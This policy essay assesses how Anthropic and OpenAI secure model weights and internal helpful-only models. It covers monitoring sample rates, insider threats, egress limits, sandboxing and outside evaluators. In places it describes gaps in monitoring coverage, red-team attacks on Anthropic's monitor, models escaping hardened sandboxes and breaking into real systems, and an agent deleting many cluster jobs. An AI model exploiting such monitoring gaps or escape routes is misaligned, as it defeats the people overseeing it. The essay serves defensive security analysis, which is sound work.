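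Both companies have also reduced standing access, meaning permissions that stay active when nobody is using them. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It makes privileged cloud users log in again every hour and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved devices and networks. OpenAI reduced standing privileges in its research environment. Neither published the number of accounts before or after, although a rough figure would be of little use to a thief. Readers therefore can't compare the numbers with RAND's caps.

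### Logging and review of internal prompts

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its internal AI use it checks. In February, a model reviewed at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of employees, and raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the remaining flags and about 20 full transcripts. A small minority of employees had opted out, for instance because they worked with private user data.

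The August report gives separate rates for different kinds of traffic, which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* sets out.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and answers from common agent software | The model's output only | All |
| Other reasoning and answers that involve tools | The model's output only | 5% |
| Actions with significant effects by common coding agents | Prompts and output | 25% |
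| Other traffic that involves tools | Prompts and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompts and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

About 50 cases a week now reach human reviewers. The low sampling rates matter because the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

An employee's request for a dangerous protocol needs no tools, so it would fall in the last row. If the system picks each exchange independently, the monitor would have about a 0.4% chance of checking at least one of 20 such requests. The chance may be higher for helpful-only models, because Anthropic may watch them more closely than its other models. Anthropic also runs separate screens for misuse such as bioweapons development, though in February these covered internal traffic "heavily but not universally".

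The sampled monitors check for misbehavior by models, not by people. In Anthropic's tests, the February version caught 91% of 187 invented cases of subtle sabotage by an AI system, and 98 to 100% of simpler attacks from outside researchers. Anthropic has published no such test with a person as the culprit. A monitor that checks whether a model is disobeying its user could easily miss a model that follows its user's instructions to do serious harm.

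A member of the research organization METR spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic clarified in a correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that the attacks had tested one key component, not the whole system. The August report says there are simple ways to disable the monitoring but describes them only in the unredacted version.

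Some use isn't logged at all. In one case, an Anthropic employee working outside the logging system gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of the agents it started deleted a large number of jobs. Colleagues found out from the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check. At the end of August, Anthropic extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on frontier models, but not to ordinary conversations.

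OpenAI relies less on sampling and more on the type of work to decide what to check. Its August system starts with classifiers that examine the model's internal activity at every token, then passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the teams on call are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which helps explain why a company might prefer to check only a sample.

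OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergoes reinforcement learning or evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, the rule covers all use with tools. The new rules close the gap that let July's test run without a monitor, but again they would not cover an employee who only exchanges text with a helpful-only model. The investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards, so they would probably not flag a biology question even if the conversation were monitored.

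Neither company says that a reviewer from outside the testing team checks each session against the project that justifies it, which is the control best suited to insider misuse.

### Insiders and states

Anthropic discloses which attackers its security is not built to stop. The stronger of its two sets of protections, called ASL-3, is meant to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes state programs that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods were still outside the scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard.

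The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. A researcher who loads helpful-only snapshots on a cluster would count even if they knew little about hacking, but a contractor who can only prompt the model probably would not. The exclusion covers misuse of a model as well as theft.

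This puts Anthropic's stated aim somewhere between SL2 and SL3, and it looks narrower than the Security Goal in Europe's Code, since both SL3 and the Code cover insiders. Anthropic may have set a wider goal elsewhere, because the February report leaves legal duties that go further to separate documents. Although the stated aim leaves insiders out of scope, Anthropic's security team runs software on servers and staff computers that looks for malicious insiders as well as outside hackers.

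OpenAI's framework commits the company to less on this point, though it sounds more complete. OpenAI screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly and watches for unusual activity. The framework does not specify how thorough the screening is, whether the company repeats it, or what kinds of attacker the security should defeat. Anthropic's narrower claim is more useful because an outsider can compare it with RAND's levels and see what is missing.

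The companies also publish little about the risk from senior insiders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. This provides some check, but neither company's account of weight security mentions the outside contacts that RAND recommends for reporting a senior official.

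### Egress limits

Both companies restrict what can leave their networks. Anthropic caps the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments. Since its security drive in the spring, its computing clusters have also blocked all outbound traffic by default. It stops staff from writing weights to cloud storage outside its perimeter. OpenAI runs models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) that restrict outbound traffic by default.

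Neither company publishes its exact rate limit. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" and says its limit makes large thefts slower and easier to detect, which would be true whether the limit delayed a thief by two days or by 20 years. A lab could disclose whether it meets RAND's yearly target for labs defending against state attackers without revealing the exact rate. This would help outsiders far more than saying only that a limit exists.

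The published controls also all deal with large files. Neither company mentions a separate check on small ones, such as the add-on that turns an ordinary model into a helpful-only one or a collection of attacks produced by an internal attacker model. Blocking outbound traffic by default protects these files from anyone who relies on the network, but it does not stop someone whose job includes taking test results out.

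### Isolation and encryption

OpenAI has made its largest changes here. After the July incident, it paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reach the internet, then let them resume one by one under stricter rules. It now designs its network controls so that breaching one component isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. This resembles the two independent layers of defense that RAND asks for at SL3. OpenAI may have more layers, but it doesn't claim the four that SL4 requires. In its first announcement about Astra, OpenAI also promised better encryption and protection for the weights of its more capable models.

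In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described training and evaluation environments with no internet connection. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the boundaries of these environments. The findings involved escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between supposedly separate tasks. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

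The October statement comes close to acknowledging models without safeguards when it warns that models in development may not have finished their safety training. But this describes early snapshots, not versions that OpenAI has deliberately stripped of refusals or trained to attack. A helpful-only model used for evaluation inside these environments would still get the same isolation.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's strictest security covers its attack-generation models. OpenAI applies that security to work with Astra, to "cyber models" and to all other cyber-related work. This clearly includes a permissive hacking model like GPT-5.5-Cyber, but it might or might not include GPT-Red, which writes prompt injections. OpenAI says its "latest internal red-teaming attackers" are testing Astra's safeguards, but it doesn't say where it keeps those attackers or who can use them.

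Astra, designated on September 1, was the first model to fall under the Preparedness Framework's rule for "Critical" models. The research model that drove the break-in at Hugging Face had no such designation, so the rule did not require OpenAI to protect it during development. OpenAI has since begun to address this. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and promised a framework to make this official. In November, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This is an improvement for internal models. It would be better if a review also followed every decision to remove a model's safeguards, since a helpful-only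 version can come from a model that has already passed review.

Anthropic keeps networks of different sensitivity apart and usually runs training and evaluations in sandboxes. After the summer's incidents, it admitted that its hacking evaluations had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. That is below SL3. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. A search of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandboxes to reach forbidden outside resources, though models had exploited several configuration mistakes.

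These measures mainly contain a model that acts on its own. They help less against a person with permission to use it, although someone who persuades an isolated model to write an exploit still has to get it out of the isolated environment. Neither company's published controls protect weights while a model is running. OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, and Anthropic's ten controls do not include confidential computing. RAND asks for encryption during use from SL4 upward, so this omission is consistent with Anthropic's admission that it isn't ready to defend against state attackers.

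### Outside testing and evaluators' access

Companies can ask outsiders to test their security or their models. Security tests mostly reduce exposure. OpenAI lists penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, and audits under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two general standards for corporate security. Anthropic has tried to align its program with the same standards and add protections specific to model weights. Neither company says that its testers receive employee credentials and play a malicious insider, as RAND recommends at SL3.

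Anthropic has also shown outsiders some of what it removes from public reports. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its published review describes the review process. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an outside review of the regular risk reports. It had not done so for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should for the next one.

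Testing a model can increase its exposure because, as Europe's Code recognizes, evaluators often need it without its safeguards. Anthropic gives versions with reduced cyber safeguards to some early customers and to organizations that test its unreleased models for hacking ability. The main safeguards it describes removing are classifiers, so these versions may not be strictly helpful-only. In its biology trials, Anthropic has given helpful-only models to participants who were probably not all employees.

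After Claude models broke into real systems during outside tests, Anthropic asked every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run the test in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and check this before every evaluation.
- Keep the access keys outside the sandbox.
- Have the model try to escape under close human supervision before the real test starts.
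- Make sure that the task is solvable, because agents tend to look for other targets when it is not.
- Give the model its limits as instructions, such as not to use the internet, and not as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning and actions as they happen, and stop the test if it goes out of bounds.

Anthropic follows these practices itself and allows internet access only by special arrangement. It is writing similar ones for partners who use Mythos 5.

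The practices should make another accidental break-in less likely, but they do much less to prevent misuse by the evaluator's own staff. They don't require evaluators to vet people, give each person a named account, limit how many can use the model, or delete dangerous answers after the test. A dishonest evaluator could follow every practice and still keep a copy of the exploits. This is a serious omission because people have already gained unauthorized access through an evaluation contractor. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labeling vendors used a flaw in a data-collection platform in April to obtain an access key that could reach Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of finding out. It is probably the same unauthorized access that Bloomberg reported.

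The practices show that evaluators connect to a model on Anthropic's servers and do not receive its weights. This limits the damage because Anthropic can read the traffic and cut off access.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They work in a secure environment on site, under rules about conflicts of interest, later employment and publication. If OpenAI restricted outside evaluators' use of helpful-only models to such an environment, it could keep dangerous answers on its own machines, and it could give evaluators named accounts and log their use, as with any other insider. But the evaluators would then depend on the company for the equipment they need to check its work.

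## Outside assessments and the dispute over cost

Some outside assessors judge the labs' security by grading their published documents, while others estimate which of RAND's security levels the labs have reached. None reports having inspected a lab's systems.

### Grades for published documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company 35 questions, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves which indicators mattered most. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic averaged 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (listed as both C and C+) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C). Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

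These grades are weak evidence of how well a company protects its weights. The institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on this protection, because they rarely disclose it, and that it has to assume official statements are true. The most relevant area is safety frameworks, where Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. But the experts graded written policies, so a company with a clear policy could do well despite weak security.

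The survey answers are more useful. One question was which safeguards a company requires when its staff use frontier models widely. One option was to restrict helpful-only models, granting only "time-bound access to staff that apply with a legitimate research need". OpenAI selected none of the options and referred to its previous answer, which describes how it monitors coding agents for misalignment. Another company selected four other safeguards, including keeping logs of all internal use for at least 30 days, but not this one. Both companies may have such a rule anyway, but neither reported it when given the option.

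OpenAI reported in the survey that it had given at least one outside evaluator a model with no harmlessness training and no filters, a point its main security statements leave open. It also offers not to keep evaluators' prompts and answers, where that is technically possible. Google DeepMind gave evaluators a model without the filters relevant to their field and did not log their use, to protect their intellectual property, though some evaluators agreed to share their prompts and the model's answers. An evaluator could therefore use a model without refusals and leave no record at the company, although OpenAI's answers don't show whether any evaluator had both arrangements.

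In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI scored the written safety policies of 12 companies. They rated each policy from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

Several criteria concern containment, meaning security that keeps people from stealing a model and the model from copying itself out. Sixty percent of the score for containment measures depends on how precisely the policy describes them, and 40% on evidence that they are sufficient. A company could also earn the score through strong outside verification, but none did. The last column of the table is a separate score for whether the policy states how strong security must be at each level of capability.

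| Company | Measures described | Evidence they suffice | Containment measures overall | Outside verification | Security targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 90% | 50% | 74% | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 10% | 49% | 10% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| G42 | 50% | 10% | 34% | 10% | 45% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 13% |
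| Google DeepMind | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 63% |
| Cohere | 25% | 10% | 19% | 10% | 13% |
| Meta | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 38% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Amazon leads on measures because its policy covers them in nearly three pages and describes using formal methods (mathematical proofs about how a system behaves) to check some of them. Google DeepMind leads on targets because it ties its models' capabilities to RAND's levels. The version of the company's policy that the Future of Life Institute reviewed recommends SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it, but it adopts only RAND's goals for each level, not the specific measures. OpenAI describes more measures but does not state how much security is enough. Judging whether a company's plan is adequate requires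 both kinds of information, and no company scores above 50% on both.

Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the model card its policy had led readers to expect. The scores are also dated, since they cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026, and predate the security changes that followed the summer's incidents. SaferAI had also helped write G42's policy. The two assessments are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own section on safety frameworks, so their agreement in ranking Anthropic and OpenAI near the top is weaker confirmation than it looks.

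### Estimates of the labs' security level

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the security of frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. It does not explain the basis for this estimate. It adds that some controls are closer to SL4, such as Anthropic's rule that certain machines run only approved programs. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data also partly meet SL4, but the company enforces them in its network, and SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

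About a year earlier, in May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4 and that some were still much lower. Her estimate is a well-informed impression from dealing with the industry, but nobody else can check it because no company publishes its level.

The two estimates would be consistent if the labs had completed SL3 in the year between them, but later evidence suggests that at least some had not. SL3 should stop insiders and have two independent layers of defense. Anthropic's stated aim excludes sophisticated insiders, and its hacking tests largely relied on one layer until this summer.

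OpenAI staff had been warning about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain weights. One of the sources said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

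An estimate of a lab's security level made without an inspection isn't very reliable, because one gap is enough to miss a level. A lab with an SL4 control could still fail SL2 because of a forgotten server. A single estimate for a whole company also hides differences between systems. The main copy of the weights may have SL3 protection while a helpful-only snapshot on a research cluster has less.

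The estimates support the claim that the labs are not ready for a determined state, since neither puts the industry as a whole at SL4 and Anthropic itself says no frontier developer meets the higher standard. They do not show whether a particular lab would stop a criminal gang or a dishonest researcher. To find out, someone would have to give testers ordinary employee accounts and see whether they could copy a helpful-only model.

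### The case for acting now

The main argument for more security is that models are improving faster than companies can protect them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months, up from every eight months previously. If that pace held, models would become about eight times as capable, by that measure, during a security upgrade that took a year. They would not necessarily become eight times as dangerous, but a company that waited for clear proof of danger would probably start too late. The essay also reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

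The other argument is that a company can start cheaply by protecting a few internal variants, as the differential security proposal recommends, because locking down a model with a dozen users and no customers causes little disruption.

Skeptics can reply that this saving is partly illusory, since a capable thief would take the ordinary weights instead. That is a good objection for theft, but it doesn't apply to an employee who can only send prompts. Named accounts, project approvals and log reviews for helpful-only models would reduce this kind of misuse even if the company changed nothing else, so they are the easiest measures to justify.

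Another objection is that expensive protection is pointless if foreign rivals will soon have equally good models. Thiergart answers that a close race gives rivals more reason to sabotage each other, and that subtle tampering with a model or its training data could go unnoticed while slowly holding the victim back. Internal test models would be a tempting target, because someone who altered the helpful-only model a lab uses as an auditor might make a dangerous new model look safe.

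### What stricter security would cost

#### Slower research

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to keep out the country's main adversaries, AsiaOne reports. This is one former employee's opinion, but former colleagues also concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI responds that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that its security program is working.

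The delays for internal test models would fall mainly on safety researchers, the people most likely to need a model without refusals. If a lab tightened access only to those models, it could slow the testing of its safeguards without slowing the work of making models more capable. Short deadlines make this worse. The longest continuous access OpenAI reported giving an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks, so a two-day wait for approval would use up about a tenth to a seventh of that time.

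Supporters of stricter security can answer that most of the delay is avoidable. A lab can approve people and projects before the model is ready, so that testers start on the first day and need further approval only when they change the project or take unusual files out. This works well for tests that consist of prompts and answers, but less well when researchers need to retrain a model or study its inner workings. Some of that work would become slower whatever the lab did.

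The financial cost of security is probably an easier problem than the time researchers lose to it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that AI companies and people who have grown rich from them pay for shared security tools, such as software that checks the supply chain automatically. It notes that the OpenAI Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to philanthropy. Thiergart proposes that governments offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to labs that reach a given security level. Both ideas would weaken the excuse that security is too expensive, but researchers would still lose the hours.

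#### Fewer outside evaluators

Requiring strict vetting and on-site work could exclude small nonprofits, university teams and foreign experts. The labs can't easily do without them. The *AI Safety Index* found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that payments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI limit the independence of some outside testing.

Companies and evaluators can also disagree about logging. A company needs records to detect misuse, but an evaluator may not want the company to see its test questions, since the company could train the next model to pass them. One compromise is to encrypt the full record so that only the company and the evaluator together can open it, while the company keeps the time, account and project name in readable form. An evaluator who had misused the model could refuse to help open the record, so the contract should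 let an outside arbitrator order its release.

#### Staff resistance and monitoring

Security rules fail if employees work around them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends surveying staff and offering security and safety teams flexible working, counseling and ethics advice. Employees do not always resist such rules. At OpenAI, they asked for stronger controls, so managers who cite staff opposition should be able to show that they consulted their staff.

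Vetting raises a fairness problem because questions about foreign contacts and travel weigh most heavily on immigrants, who may have family abroad and nothing to hide. Thiergart argues that the United States should welcome foreign staff who want to work on its side and can pass new kinds of checks. Checks based on a person's access and behavior more than on nationality would fit that approach better, and would be more likely to catch a citizen who had been bribed.

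Monitoring can also reveal a lot about innocent people. AsiaOne reports that, in the recording-device case at OpenAI, a court filing alleges the engineer used the company's internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A review of the tool's logs might have caught this, but it would also have covered every colleague who used the tool, including anyone asking how to word a complaint about their manager.

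A system built to catch spies could also expose whistleblowers, and an employee might reasonably fear that it would be used to find out who had spoken to a regulator. Of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, and the index's experts judged that OpenAI's record did not match its policy.

The best answer is to keep the monitoring narrow. The lab can tell people beforehand that it records every session with a helpful-only model, and they have little reason to put anything private in one. It can also forbid managers to search the logs for critics and require investigators to record why they opened a session. Narrow monitoring is much easier to defend than reading everyone's messages, though it would miss an insider who never used the model.

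### What has to stay secret

Labs argue that describing their security would help attackers. This is clearly true of some details, such as which accounts are exempt from a rule, what score sets off an alarm, where the decoys are or which server holds a spare snapshot. But labs often use this argument to withhold far more than it justifies.

Amazon's policy names the encryption standard it uses, AES-256, and the certified system that manages its keys. Naming the standard reveals little, because it is public and its strength depends on keeping the key secret. Amazon also sells its key management system to customers, so it has a commercial reason to be open that other labs may lack. But naming a specific product shows attackers where to look for flaws, so a company could instead publish what the control achieves.

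Secrecy also does little against insiders. Redactions may hinder an outside criminal, but a dishonest employee could already have the full text. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's policy is to share unredacted risk reports with many employees.

For helpful-only and attack-generation models, a lab could divide the information as follows.

| Subject | Safe to publish | For an auditor to confirm privately |
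|---|---|---|
| Attackers the security should stop | RAND grade, and whether it includes insiders | Results of attempted break-ins |
| Inventory | Kinds of model kept and how often the lab searches for stray copies | Whether a fresh search finds copies missing from the list |
| People who can send prompts | A range, such as 20 to 50 | Names, approvals and accounts that should have expired |
| Egress | Whether the limit meets RAND's yearly target | The actual limit, and whether a large test transfer fails |
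| Session review | Share of sessions that someone outside the team checks | Whether reviewers notice a planted request that fits no project |
| Exceptions | How many controls have them | What they are and who approved them |
| Deletion | Longest time the lab keeps a test model | Proof that the lab destroyed the keys |

Some of these disclosures would embarrass a lab with weak security, and revealing a serious gap might attract attackers. A lab could reasonably take a few months to fix such a gap before publishing, provided that an auditor knew about it and held the lab to a deadline.

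Anthropic already has part of such an arrangement. It requires an outside review when a risk report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewer sees everything except what the company withholds to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and comments on whether the public redactions are justified. But Anthropic's separate yearly review of its policy checks only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked, so an auditor could confirm that a two-person rule exists but miss that one person can bypass it.

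Public rules may soon make outside audits more common. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, and the White House accord sets a December deadline for hiring auditors. The auditors' findings about internal models will depend on how much they may test. They can do most of the checks in the table without using a helpful-only model or taking away its answers. They can work on the company's premises, watch staff run the searches and test transfers, and leave with only the results.
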